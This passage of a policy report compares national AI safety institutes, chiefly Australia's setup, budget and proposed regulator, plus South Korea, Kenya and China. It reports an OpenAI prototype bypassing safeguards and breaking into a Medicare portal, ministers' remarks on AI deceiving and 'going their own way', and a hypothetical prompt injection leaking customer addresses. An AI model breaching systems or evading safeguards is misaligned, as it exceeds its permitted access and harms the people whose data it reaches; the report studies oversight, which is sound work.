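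Dropping the guardrails also weakened the institute. The department had proposed requiring companies that train the most powerful general-purpose models to look for dangerous capabilities and disclose large training runs to the government. An institute could have used that information to decide which models to examine first. The requirement would have been difficult to enforce against a company in California, but without it the institute has to rely on what developers choose to share.

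The government also dropped a planned source of independent advice. Its 2024–25 budget had set aside A$21.6 million for the National AI Centre and a permanent AI advisory body, which would have drawn on civil society, industry and universities. In December 2025 the government confirmed that it would not create the body, according to Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025). The institute, by contrast, is part of a government department.

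In *Interview with Patricia Karvelas, ABC Afternoon Briefing* (2026), Karvelas asked the minister, Ayres, whether Husic had been right about guardrails. Ayres did not answer directly and instead talked about a planned law on large data centres, which would cover matters such as their energy and water use.

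## Setting up Australia's institute: money, staff, launch and the proposed regulator

When ministers announced Australia's institute on 25 November 2025, it had no director and no testing laboratory, and the government had not said what it would cost. But the department that hosts it already had officials who followed new AI risks and worked with institutes abroad. Briefings the department later released under freedom of information law describe how those officials planned to build the rest of the institute.

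### The plan for the first five months

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources ran the institute's setup as an internal project. In the week of the announcement, officials planned to set up a project board, which would settle the scope, budget, risks and performance measures, and a team to manage the daily work. They also had to decide which of their existing duties could wait. From December they would bring in staff, buy computer systems and start building a testing capability. They expected in-house testing of frontier AI to be running by 30 April 2026.

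The officials listed what could delay them: interest from applicants, purchasing, security, and help from other parts of the department, including its personnel and computing staff. They also expected work to slow over the summer holidays in December and January.

Because the institute is part of a government department, it must follow public service rules. It hires on merit through open competition, and its staff have the same duties on security and conflicts of interest as other public servants. A recruit who still owned shares in an AI company they had worked for would have to declare them and probably stay out of tests of that company's models. For computing, the institute follows the law on public spending, a protective security framework and guidance from the government's Digital Transformation Agency.

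These rules work well for buying laptops, but a testing team needs less common items, such as rented graphics processors, accounts with several AI developers and an isolated network where an AI agent can attack practice targets without reaching the internet. Each purchase needs its own security decision, which is worth some delay given the trouble the British institute had with internet access in its cyber tests.

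### Four teams in one branch

The institute is a branch of the department's Technology and Digital Policy Division. Officials described four teams in a February 2026 briefing to ministers.

| Team | Main tasks |
|---|---|
| Emerging AI Risks | Follow AI developments and spot new risks and harms early |
| Technical AI Safety Evaluation | Test advanced systems and carry out safety research |
| AI Risk Advisory | Advise agencies and regulators, and work with outside experts and the intelligence agencies |
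| AI Regulatory Engagement | Sort requests from the public sector, pass on information, follow changes in the law and track what regulators do about known risks |

Suppose the evaluation team found that a new model could copy anyone's voice from a few seconds of recording. The emerging risks team would look for signs that criminals were already using it. The advisory team would work out what agencies should do. The regulatory engagement team would pass the finding to the authorities that deal with scams and later check whether they had acted. The National AI Centre would turn the advice into guidance, for example telling companies to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity.

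The department made the centre the main channel to industry and the public because the centre already had the contacts and websites. The institute therefore doesn't need to build its own advice service. But businesses will usually hear about a danger from an organisation whose job is to get them to use the technology, unless the institute also publishes the original finding.

Only one of the four teams tests AI systems. The other three monitor, advise and coordinate. This suits a body that has to support many regulators, but it leaves less money for testing. An institute modelled on Britain's would probably assign a larger share of its staff to testing.

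### A director and a launch

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources advertised for a general manager of the institute on 31 December 2025 and closed applications on 1 February, according to its notice *General manager, ai safety institute*. The appointee could work in any of five cities. In another copy of the notice, *General Manager, AI Safety Institute*, the department accepted degrees in fields from computer science and mathematics to law and economics, and asked for someone who could deal with engineers, ministers and intelligence professionals. The job was in Band 1, the lowest of the three senior executive grades in the Australian public service.

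Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist, got the job and started in May 2026, according to two unnamed sources cited by Australia's ABC News (2026). The department confirmed the appointment but gave the title as "general manager, AI governance", and said Conroy's team was working to establish the institute. An acting general manager with the same title had been the contact for the February briefing, so the institute may have grown out of an existing branch.

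Conroy had worked on policies for evaluating and managing AI risks in the Queensland government, and would stay on as the air force's lead for responsible AI, according to Daily Nous' *Philosopher to Head Australian Government’s AI Safety Institute* (2026). This experience is useful for a body that advises agencies and works with the intelligence services, but it offers less of the Silicon Valley credibility that Michael Noetel had asked for in Information Age's *Bravo! Australia to establish AI Safety Institute*. The air force job also takes some of the time Conroy needs to build the institute. Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025) had named leadership and a clear mission as critical to the institute's success.

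| Step | Plan | Event |
|---|---|---|
| General manager | Recruitment planning from late November 2025 | Conroy started in May 2026 |
| In-house testing of frontier AI | Running by 30 April 2026 | Charlton said in July 2026 that testing had begun |
| Institute open | "Early in 2026" (Ayres), then "from April 2026" (the department) | Operational on 2 June 2026 |

Ayres gave the first of those opening dates at the press conference on the day of the announcement. The launch came about a month after the department's target, a small delay by the standards of government technology projects and much shorter than the wait for money at France's INESIA. More oddly, the plan was to have the laboratory running before its permanent head arrived, so officials would have chosen the equipment and the first tests without the person who would be responsible for them.

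It is also unclear how much testing equipment was working on 2 June. Charlton announced the opening in a speech that was mostly about industry, and said Australia could either build an AI industry or "rent it". Digital Watch reported that the government saw public trust as essential to building one and wanted the institute to strengthen that trust. This gives the institute a political purpose, which good test results would serve better than bad ones.

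### What A$29.8 million buys

The government gave the institute A$29.8 million over four years in its December 2025 budget update, followed by A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. The four-year sum averages A$7.45 million a year, but the split may be uneven because the first financial year ended on 30 June 2026, four weeks after the launch. If the government set aside only A$4 million for that year, for example, the other three would average A$8.6 million.

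The A$7.9 million for 2029–30 may not be an increase after inflation. If prices rise by 2.5% a year, it will buy about as much as A$7.2 million did in 2025–26. The government has therefore planned for an institute that stays roughly the same size, regardless of how AI develops.

The department has not said how many people the institute employs. If two-thirds of its average annual funding goes on staff, and each person costs between A$200,000 and A$250,000 including pension contributions, office space and support, the institute could afford roughly 20 to 25 people. If the evaluation team is twice the size of each of the other teams, it would have eight to ten people.

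About A$2.5 million a year would remain for computing, travel and outside research. Renting a server with eight high-end graphics processors around the clock costs about A$350,000 a year, assuming A$5 an hour for each processor. One or two such servers would be enough to run large downloadable models and examine how they work, but far too few to train anything like a frontier model, which the institute does not need to do.

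Testing a company's model over the internet is cheaper still. At an average price of A$10 per million tokens, one attempt at the British network simulation would cost A$1,000 if it used the full limit of 100 million tokens, and a series of ten would cost A$10,000. The institute could afford dozens of such series a year.

Building the simulation is the expensive part. Five engineers working on one for a year would cost A$1 million or more and take up at least half of the evaluation team. The institute will get far more from its budget by borrowing tests from partners than by designing its own. It also has to keep its engineers when AI companies can pay much more than a public service grade allows.

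These figures leave out help that other agencies pay for. According to the Australian AI Safety Institute's *About us* page, the institute has its own technical specialists and also works with CSIRO, the national science agency, and the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles electronic intelligence and cyber security. As in France, though, these partners also have other work.

### What the institute has done so far

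In July 2026 Charlton gave researchers in Sydney the fullest public account yet of the institute's work. In the speech, *AI Safety Forum*, he thanked Liming Zhu, CSIRO's research director, and Tiberio Caetano, chief scientist of the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body that works on responsible AI. CSIRO and the Gradient Institute are the safety institute's partners in its first two known research projects.

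The project with the Gradient Institute studies problems that arise when AI agents interact, which testing each agent alone may miss. For example, one company's purchasing agent and another's sales agent might both behave well when tested separately, but together agree on a price that neither company would have approved. The project with CSIRO studies alignment, which means making AI systems act in line with their users' goals and values.

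Charlton also warned that AI systems were "cheating, deceiving, going their own way". Dudley-Nicholson and Garbutt-Young reported in *'Deceiving' AI tech to be expanded in Australia* that government agencies had begun testing powerful models. A version of the story in the Shepparton News attributes the testing to the institute. Neither report is evidence of what the Australian testers found. Tests by AI companies and foreign researchers had already shown most of the behaviour Charlton described.

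In the announcement, Ayres (2025) promised technical assessments and published research for industry, academics and the public. So far the institute's publications page lists reports and joint tests to which Australians contributed, including work on different languages and on the risk that agents leak data or commit fraud. The institute does not appear to have published an evaluation of its own that names a model and gives its scores. Outsiders cannot judge the quality of its testing without at least one such report, though six months is a short time for a new team to produce one.

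The institute has been quicker to make agreements. Charlton and Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, signed one between the two countries' institutes. Charlton said the institutes will share information about new risks and testing practice and do joint research. For a team that cannot afford to build many tests, access to British methods may help more than a modest budget increase. The Australian institute also has memorandums with frontier AI companies and sponsors the forum where Charlton spoke in July.

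### The argument over funding

Critics complained about the budget before the launch. Kate Chaney's *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (2026), published in April on the independent MP's website, argues that A$30 million over four years is far too little. It puts the British institute's funding at 16 times the Australian figure and links that money to Britain's early access to Anthropic's Mythos model.

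Funding helps an institute get access to models, because developers have more reason to share a model with a team that can find serious faults in it. But even the British institute has no right of access, as the refusals reported in September 2026 showed, so sixteen times the budget would not have guaranteed Australia's institute a model to test.

At a Senate hearing shortly after Conroy's appointment, Ayres defended the institute against the same complaint. The minister said it would have features comparable to those of its foreign counterparts and could deal with the risks, according to *AI on a budget*, a report by Australia's national news agency, AAP. The comparison is fair as to functions, since the institute monitors, tests and advises like the others. It does not address scale, because an institute with eight testers can have the same functions as one with eighty.

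In July, Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney who had criticised the National AI Plan, called the institute a critical step but doubted that its budget was enough (Weatherall, 2026, *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*). Britain had allocated about A$460 million to its institute in its 2025 spending review. Singapore's institute has about A$11 million a year, and Canada's has about A$50 million over five years.

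Singapore and Canada are more useful comparisons because neither is trying to match Britain. Canada spends about a third more than Australia in an average year, and Singapore, with less than a quarter of Australia's population, spends almost 50% more than Australia. Matching Singapore's budget would cost Australia about A$3.5 million more a year. That would pay for roughly 15 more specialists, which could more than double the evaluation team.

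Weatherall reported strong support at the Sydney forum for a much higher budget. Attendees work on AI safety and some could benefit from the money, but they also know best what the work costs. Weatherall also noted that even the British sum is tiny compared with the US$19 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025. At that rate, OpenAI spent the equivalent of the Australian institute's average annual budget every two to three hours.

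Besides a bigger institute, Weatherall's article called for a legal duty of care for online services and help for people cut off from digital technology. It also noted that public interest researchers need computing power. The government does not seem to have replied directly, but by then ministers were already preparing a policy change that covered much more than the institute's budget.

### An OpenAI model in a Medicare portal

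On 18 June 2026, 16 days after the institute opened, an AI agent developed by OpenAI got into an Australian government website without permission. EconoTimes' *Australia Proposes AI Regulator With Penalty Powers After OpenAI Portal Access* (2026) gives the date. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* identifies the site as the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which provides figures on the use of public health insurance.

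The system was a prototype that OpenAI was still training. It bypassed safeguards and hacked into the site, according to CNA's *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) reported that it reached both public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct consequences minor but said a similar incident elsewhere could be more serious.

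In July, Charlton warned about AI systems "going their own way". One had done so on a government server about four weeks earlier, but the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised again when a parliamentary committee questioned him in October. He said the company had added monitoring so that staff could stop training if a model used the internet in a way it should not, and that OpenAI would support compulsory reporting of such incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The monitoring is sensible, but it relies on OpenAI, which took months to tell Australia what had happened.

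A better-funded institute would probably not have prevented the breach. Institutes usually test finished or nearly finished models, and this model was still in training inside an American company. Tighter control of the model's internet access could have prevented the breach, and a duty to report incidents would have shortened the delay. Australia could not require either from OpenAI at the time.

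### From existing laws to a regulator

The government had begun to move away from its December 2025 position before it heard about the Medicare breach. Albanese's speech on AI on 15 July signalled a significant shift, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised a set of "Australian Standards for AI". Parliament appointed a joint committee on AI on 20 August. The breach then gave the government a specific Australian case to cite, which the debate over mandatory guardrails had lacked.

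The committee wrote to Albanese on 12 October with early advice. Its members, from both main parties, wanted independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. They also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training models in Australia. That condition could influence companies that hope to build large data centres there, but it wouldn't affect those that train their models elsewhere.

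On 10 November Albanese announced that the government would make safety and security duties compulsory for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia, and create a regulator to enforce them. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) and White describe the main duties. A company would have to:

- assess the risks of its models
- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
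- allow independent evaluation of its models
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- keep disclosing its safety and security framework, the document that explains how it manages serious risks

The duties on security and reporting respond directly to the Medicare case. The package is much narrower than the guardrails the government dropped in 2025. It covers the companies that build the most powerful models and leaves out most organisations that use AI, so a supermarket that ranks job applicants with software would have no new obligations.

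The government also published 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the incident and accepted them all. One was to consider making companies report misaligned behaviour, where a model acts against its developer's or user's intentions, even if no system has been breached. Another was to look at reforming criminal law. The review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm, if harm results (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

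Ordinary hacking laws are written for people who intend to break in, and it is hard to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended to enter a Medicare portal. Several Australian experts had called for the company to be prosecuted. When a journalist asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, Albanese did not answer directly. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

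Several of the recommendations require the government only to consider something, so accepting them does not commit it to act. The full review remains secret, which Albanese attributed to national security. Richard Marles, the defence minister, said the review showed that Australia already had very good cyber security protections, but outsiders cannot check this without the full report.

Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, expects legislation in early 2027 and notes that the government has not specified the civil penalties. According to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, the joint committee's final report in late November also recommended a regulator, as one of more than 40 proposals on subjects from copyright to small business. Support from both main parties on the committee improves the bill's chances, but parliament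 still has to settle the details, and frontier companies have none of these duties in Australia until it passes a law.

### The institute's job under the proposed law

According to Information Age, officials said the institute would carry out the independent safety assessments. The new regulator would enforce the duties and could penalise a company that refused to have its models checked. The institute would stay in the department and would still not be an enforcement body, but companies would have a legal reason to cooperate with it.

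This would fix the biggest weakness in the institute's original design, its dependence on what developers choose to share. But it might also make developers more guarded. An engineer who now talks freely to a testing team about a strange result may want to consult a lawyer first if a regulator that can fine the company will see it too. The law could reduce this problem by protecting companies that report a fault promptly and fix it.

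The institute's methods would also have to meet a higher standard if a regulator used its results to penalise companies. A research team can publish a rough score with caveats and improve the test the next year. A penalised company's lawyers would ask whether another laboratory could repeat the result, whether the testers had used the right settings and whether they had kept complete records. The institute needs to make these checks routine before its first contested case.

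Capacity is a more immediate problem. Suppose the law covered five developers and each released four important models or updates a year. A team of ten that did nothing else for 44 working weeks could spend just over two weeks on each of the 20 assessments. That is enough time to run existing tests, but not to investigate a result that looks wrong or to design a test for a new kind of danger. The team would have to drop its research or examine only some of the models.

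The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, raised the same concern about skills and asked the government to define what people who test models and investigate incidents must be able to do. "Where are those people in the plan?" asked its chief executive, Prins Ralson. The government does not appear to have announced extra money or posts for the institute along with its new role.

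The government could make developers pay for the assessments, as Australia already does with companies that want approval to sell medicines. Fee income would grow with the number of models, unlike a fixed budget of A$7.9 million a year. Fees would also make the institute partly dependent on the companies it tests, so the regulator should collect the money and pass it on. Private evaluators could do some of the work, which White's description of the duty as "third-party" evaluation would allow. The institute would still need enough experts of its own to judge the quality of outside assessments.

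## Using a research institute or an existing office: South Korea, Kenya and others

South Korea founded its institute inside a large state laboratory. By September 2026 the institute had six people to evaluate AI systems, fewer than the eight to ten that Australia can probably afford, although it had opened 18 months before Australia's. Kenya has no dedicated institute and sends a presidential envoy to the Network. In China, an association of research organisations deals with foreign institutes.

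### South Korea: an institute inside a state laboratory

The Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) hosts South Korea's AI safety institute. Before choosing its functions, officials visited Britain, the United States and Japan to study the institutes there. They planned to open with ten ETRI employees and some staff on loan from elsewhere, and to hire about 20 more people from 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. When the institute opened on 27 November 2024, eight people had moved over from ETRI. Its staff was expected to grow to 18 by January and eventually to about 30, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*.

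ETRI could already employ people and sign contracts, so South Korea avoided the legal gap that may have delayed the money for France's INESIA. Korea AISI still hires through ETRI's recruitment site. On its *AISI Career* web page, the institute seeks people who have tested language models or attacked their safeguards, but also experience with safety-critical software, nuclear systems and health care. Nuclear engineers have had to show that a dangerous failure is rare enough to accept, which few AI researchers have done.

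Asia Business Daily linked the institute's position under ETRI to a shortage of staff for international work and for helping companies.

Korea AISI's *Organization* lists three specialist sections and a support section:

- **AI Safety Policy and International Collaboration** studies policy, works with foreign institutes and deals with AI risks to national security.
- **AI Safety Framework** classifies risks, develops test methods, runs evaluations and builds the equipment for them.
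- **AI Safety Research** plans and carries out more basic research.

The director, Kim Myung-joo, is a computer scientist and security expert who has led a research centre on AI security and ethics since 2019, according to Korea AISI's *AISI Leadership*.

### Six evaluators and a small share of the budget

Lee Jeong-heon, a member of parliament for the governing Democratic Party, made the figure of six evaluators public, according to the journalist Kim Dong-won's *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (2026). Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026) put the number at 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States, and reported that the Korean institute also had much less money and computing power than its British, American and Japanese counterparts.

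The two countries may have counted staff differently. The British total could include researchers and engineers who seldom run evaluations, while the Korean figure seems to leave out policy staff. Even if only 20 of the 200 people in the British total tested models full time, Britain would have more than three times as many testers as South Korea.

The government's spending plans for 2027 follow a similar pattern, with 27.4 billion won (about US$19 million at 1,450 won to the dollar) for AI safety and trust and more than 6 trillion won for AI performance and infrastructure. The safety budget covers the whole field, so the institute's share is presumably smaller. At a parliamentary audit in October, Lee Ju-hee, another Democratic Party member, asked whether the science ministry was pressing only the accelerator. The ministry promised to announce safety measures in December 2026, according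 to Edaily's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026).

Both critics belong to the governing party, which makes it harder for the ministry to dismiss the complaint as opposition politics. But more money alone would not solve the problem. The institute planned for about 30 people across three sections, so it would have had few evaluators even when fully staffed.

### The industry consortium

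The institute makes up for some of this by working with companies and universities. In November 2024 it set up a consortium in which small groups of members carry out specific research projects. Each company and university first presented what it could contribute. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Safety Research Director*, the institute planned to work with LG, the internet companies Naver and Kakao, and others to develop a system for managing AI risks.

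According to Korea AISI's *Collaboration*, the consortium is meant to connect these members with the government and the Network. It gives the government information and advice, and the government gives it policy direction. The consortium also follows developments abroad, contributes its research to the Network's discussions and works to make Korean and foreign evaluations compatible.

A member might find that a hidden instruction on a web page could make its shopping agent reveal customers' addresses. The institute could then turn the case into a test for other companies' agents, warn the ministry and offer the test to foreign institutes. A public body working alone might not hear of the fault until someone had exploited it.

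But the companies that help write the tests also sell the systems the institute tests. A company that knows the questions can train its model to pass them without making it safer, and if it helps choose the pass mark, it has a reason to prefer an easy one. The institute could reduce both problems by keeping some questions secret from all members and setting any pass mark itself.

### What the institute evaluates

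The institute concentrates on risks it thinks the state should manage. Korea AISI's *AI Safety Assessment* gives the examples of models that could help someone obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without consent. These examples are much closer to the British list of dangers than the general wording of South Korea's AI Basic Act is.

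Most of the South Korean institute's known evaluations cover domestic systems. Its director described them to Kim Dong-won in *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (2026), for the institute's second anniversary. The institute has assessed the safety of models in a government programme to develop Korean foundation models. It also took part in checks at Kakao and the National Assembly before they put AI systems into use, and studied the safety of AI agents with a research institute in Singapore.

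One reason the director gave for testing in South Korea is that the same model can get different safety results in English and Korean. As with tests in Hindi, native speakers have to check the translated questions, and testers need enough questions to tell a real difference from chance. If a model gave dangerous answers to 2 of 100 questions in English and 6 of 100 in Korean, the gap could easily be chance. If it gave 10 and 30 dangerous answers out of 500, the gap would probably be real.

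Agents take more computing power to test. The director wants evaluators to watch an agent use several tools in a simulated environment until it finishes a task, because its answers to set questions do not show how it will act. These runs are long, like those in the British network simulation, and testers have to repeat them.

The institute cannot do all this itself, and the director does not want it to. Testing whether a model helps make dangerous chemicals requires different experts from testing whether it encourages addiction in teenagers. The director plans for specialist companies to carry out evaluations in their own fields, with the institute helping them reach an international standard. That is sensible for a team of six, provided the institute keeps enough expertise to judge the companies' work.

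### Confidential results

Asia Business Daily reported that the institute would not disclose its evaluation results. The director pointed out that institutions use different evaluation criteria, so comparing their scores can be misleading. Keeping results private may also help persuade companies to volunteer for tests, since they do not want bad scores made public.

The drawback is that outsiders cannot judge the testing. A member of parliament who wants to know whether six evaluators are enough cannot see what they found or missed.

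Canada's institute has suggested a compromise in a paper that the AI Security Institute summarised in 2026. It says evaluators should clearly explain the purpose and method of a test but withhold details that others could misuse, such as weapons-related questions or working ways around a safeguard. It also advises keeping sensitive test data private, partly because future models could learn the answers from it. South Korea could follow this advice without naming every company it tests. It has less reason for secrecy with publicly funded models.

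Much of the institute's other published work explains AI safety, which is useful to Korean officials but does not show how a particular model behaves. In March 2026 it released a Korean edition of the International AI Safety Report, with added examples of Korean law and technology from consortium members, according to Korea AISI's *2025년 국제 인공지능 안전 보고서 한국어 버전 공개* (2026). *Putting Research into Policy Action* (2025), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, describes the two institutes' joint study of AI risks.

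### What the AI Basic Act changes

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, a month after the institute opened. According to the OECD, the Act combines 19 earlier bills and covers research, data and support for the AI industry as well as safety.

The Act stops a minister from simply rewriting the institute's tasks, but it does not guarantee a particular number of staff. The figure of six evaluators dates from eight months after the Act took effect.

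The Act does not seem to have settled the institute's access to models either. In November 2026 the director still described pre-release access as a future task that would take diplomacy and new rules, and said companies do not invite the institute just because it wants to test something. The institute also cannot approve or stop a release.

On 12 November 2026 the ministry and the institute launched a group of 80 members of the public who will report AI errors and dangers. The institute will check the reports, use them in its research and share them with the companies concerned. It also plans to open a website, possibly in early 2027, where anyone can report harm from AI and get information or a referral to the right authority.

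The director argues that people need somewhere to report harm, since an agent acting for one person can harm somebody who has never used AI. The reports may also reveal faults that no tester thought of. However, every report takes time to check, so the website will need its own staff, or checking reports will take up the evaluators' time.

Two other proposals would help the evaluators more directly. The institute has asked the government for a testing facility cut off from outside networks, which Korean companies could share. The director also wants a procedure for obtaining information about incidents abroad that harm Korean users, including logs of an AI system's instructions and actions. Such a procedure would have been useful to Australia after the Medicare breach in 2026.

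### Kenya: an envoy instead of an institute

Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, represented the country when the Network first met, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. President William Ruto had created the post in March 2024. Kenya was the first African country to have a technology envoy, as Opoku noted in *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*.

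Most of the office's known work is diplomacy. *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules* (Orwongo, 2026) reports that Kenya led other countries in adopting a resolution on AI at the United Nations Environment Assembly in December 2025. This approach has given Kenya a voice in international discussions for far less than a laboratory would cost, and Opoku praises it and recommends it to other African governments.

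The envoy's office sometimes relies on a university for expertise. A professor at Jomo Kenyatta University of Agriculture and Technology (JKUAT) signed an agreement in Geneva for both the university and the office, making them founding members of a UN-supported AI network. According to JKUAT, that network will work on training, ethics and plans for national AI centres. The Kenyan government does not appear to have founded a safety institute since it joined the Network, but in 2026 the AI Security Institute listed Kenya among the places whose "Institutes" the Network brings together.

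Kenya's AI strategy for 2025–2030 aims to turn the country from a consumer of AI into a net exporter of its own products, according to the International Science Council (2026). The council also found that foreign grants and multinational companies pay for most AI research in Kenya, and that the country has no dedicated AI law and relies on its Data Protection Act of 2019.

If a multinational company paid for a future institute, the institute might have to test its sponsor's models. Without its own testers, Kenya depends on others to find faults that mainly affect Kenyans. If a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice in Swahili, Thigo could complain to the developer, but the complaint would be more persuasive if it included test results from a few hundred answers.

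### China: an association with a safety role abroad

China was not a founding member of the Network. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) appeared shortly before the Paris summit of February 2025, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) interpreted it as the government's answer to foreign safety institutes. Its Chinese name includes the term "research network" and lists "development" before "safety".

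The association's origins are less governmental than that suggests. Leading Chinese AI experts largely founded it, as the title of Singer, Elmgren and Guest's *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025) indicates. Singer, Elmgren and Guest considered the founding a pivotal moment for how China governs frontier AI, but expected difficulties at home and with other countries. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* praised the experts but doubted they could easily turn their ambitions into influence.

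The association's members do much of its practical work. For the Paris summit, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and an institute at Tsinghua University organised the association's event on progress in AI technology and its uses, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). In July 2026 the association held a closed meeting in Shanghai on testing frontier AI and protecting critical infrastructure, according to the same Tsinghua institute's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). That subject is much closer to an AI safety institute's work than the Paris event's was. A closed meeting can help experts from rival countries speak frankly, but it leaves outsiders with little to assess.

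Another organisation may take over the association's international role. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the new WAIO, an international body representing China and its allies, would replace the association as the country's main vehicle for AI safety. The Shanghai meeting shows that the association was still active in mid-2026, but not which of the two the government supports more.

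China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, works through a standards committee, TC260, which updates a national framework for AI safety. A foreign institute that wants to influence Chinese rules may therefore need to talk to the regulator or its committee as well as the association.

### Other countries

A 2026 paper from Singapore's institute, described by the AI Security Institute, gives technical advice on testing whole AI systems instead of only the models inside them. For example, a model might refuse to reveal private information in a laboratory test but disclose it once a company connects the model to a customer database. The paper advises evaluators to build realistic test environments and to measure how a system reaches a result as well as the result itself.

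Brazil, Taiwan, Malaysia and the Gulf states were not on the Network's 2026 membership list. Germany, Italy and Spain take part only through the European Union. Spain's AI supervision agency is a regulator.

### How to tell an institute from a label

A government can announce an AI safety institute in an afternoon. Five checks help to show whether it has more than a name:

1. **Named leadership.** Developers and parliament know who is responsible.
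2. **Budget.** The body has money for its own work, whether or not a host organisation manages it.
3. **Technical staff.** Some people have testing as their main job.
4. **Published evaluations.** At least one report gives the system, method and result.
5. **Access to models.** Developers let the staff test systems, preferably before release.

| Check | South Korea | Kenya | China |
|---|---|---|---|
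| Named leadership | Yes, a director | An envoy with wider duties | Prominent experts, but no clear single head |
| Budget | State money, amount for the institute unclear | None known for an institute | None known |
| Technical staff | Six evaluators | None known | Experts at member organisations |
| Published evaluations | Joint research, but company results confidential | None known of its own | None known under the association's name |
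| Access to models | Some Korean systems, no assured access to others | None known | None known for the association itself |

South Korea has a small institute. It is weakest at publishing, which it could improve without a new law or more staff. Kenya has a designated body that can negotiate but cannot test AI systems. China's association is harder to classify because some of its members may be able to run advanced evaluations. Until they do so under the association's name, it is better described as a network of experts.

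Of these checks, a published evaluation is the best single piece of evidence, because other laboratories can try to repeat it. The others are weaker because naming a director is easy, a budget may go on conferences, and access depends partly on the companies. Kenya could produce an evaluation without building a British-style institute, by paying three or four university researchers to test downloadable models in Swahili and publish the results.

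## Getting access to models and testing them with a small team

Kenya could start with downloadable models, but developers keep most of the strongest models on their own computers, so a newer institute that wants to test those needs another way to access them.

### Five routes to a model

| Route | When testing can start | What the institute can test | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | On release | Answers, agents and safeguards as customers meet them | The model without its safeguards, and its inner workings |
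| Open weights | On release | The whole model, with or without safeguards | Usually the training data |
| Agreement with the developer | Before release, if the developer is willing | Whatever the developer offers | Anything outside the agreement |
| Results from a partner institute | When the partner is free to share them | Nothing directly | Often the logs and settings behind the results |
| Legal right | When the law says | What the law covers | Whatever the law leaves out |

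The easiest way to test a model is through its public interface, but the results are hard to interpret. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to attack a water plant, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter in front of it. An outside tester usually cannot tell which, and so cannot know what the model would do if someone stole it or bypassed the filter. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) add in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

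Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run them. With open weights, testers can remove the safeguards, study the calculations inside the model and repeat a test years later on the same version. The drawback is that open models tend to lag behind closed ones. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. An institute that tested only open models would therefore learn of a new cyber ability months after the closed models' first customers, though at about the time when criminals could use it without being monitored.

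An institute normally needs the developer's agreement to test a closed model before release. The US government announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and its older partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continued on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

The later entrants have less to rely on when seeking access to models. Australia's institute has memorandums with frontier AI companies, but a memorandum normally records intentions and gives neither side a right to demand anything. As of November 2026, South Korea's institute still had no assured access to models before their release. Neither the French nor the Indian institute seems able to sign a contract in its own name, so a developer would first have to work out whom to deal with. France does have its own frontier developer,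 Mistral, which has more reason than a Californian company to want the French state's goodwill.

Australia can also access models through its intelligence services. Abigail Bradshaw, head of the Australian Signals Directorate, told a parliamentary inquiry that the agency had access to "the most advanced frontier models available", according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (2026). But this access did not oblige developers to tell Australia what their models had done elsewhere, and Bradshaw said the agency was learning about abnormal behaviour and escapes by AI agents "largely through media reporting and voluntary conversations".

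A small institute can get a partner's test results at almost no cost. According to NIST (2025), the American and British institutes worked together in 2025 on security faults in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and both companies published the improvements they then made. A third country could learn from this that the faults had existed, but it would need the details of the test to find out whether the same attack worked in its own language. A partner can share only what its agreement with the developer allows.

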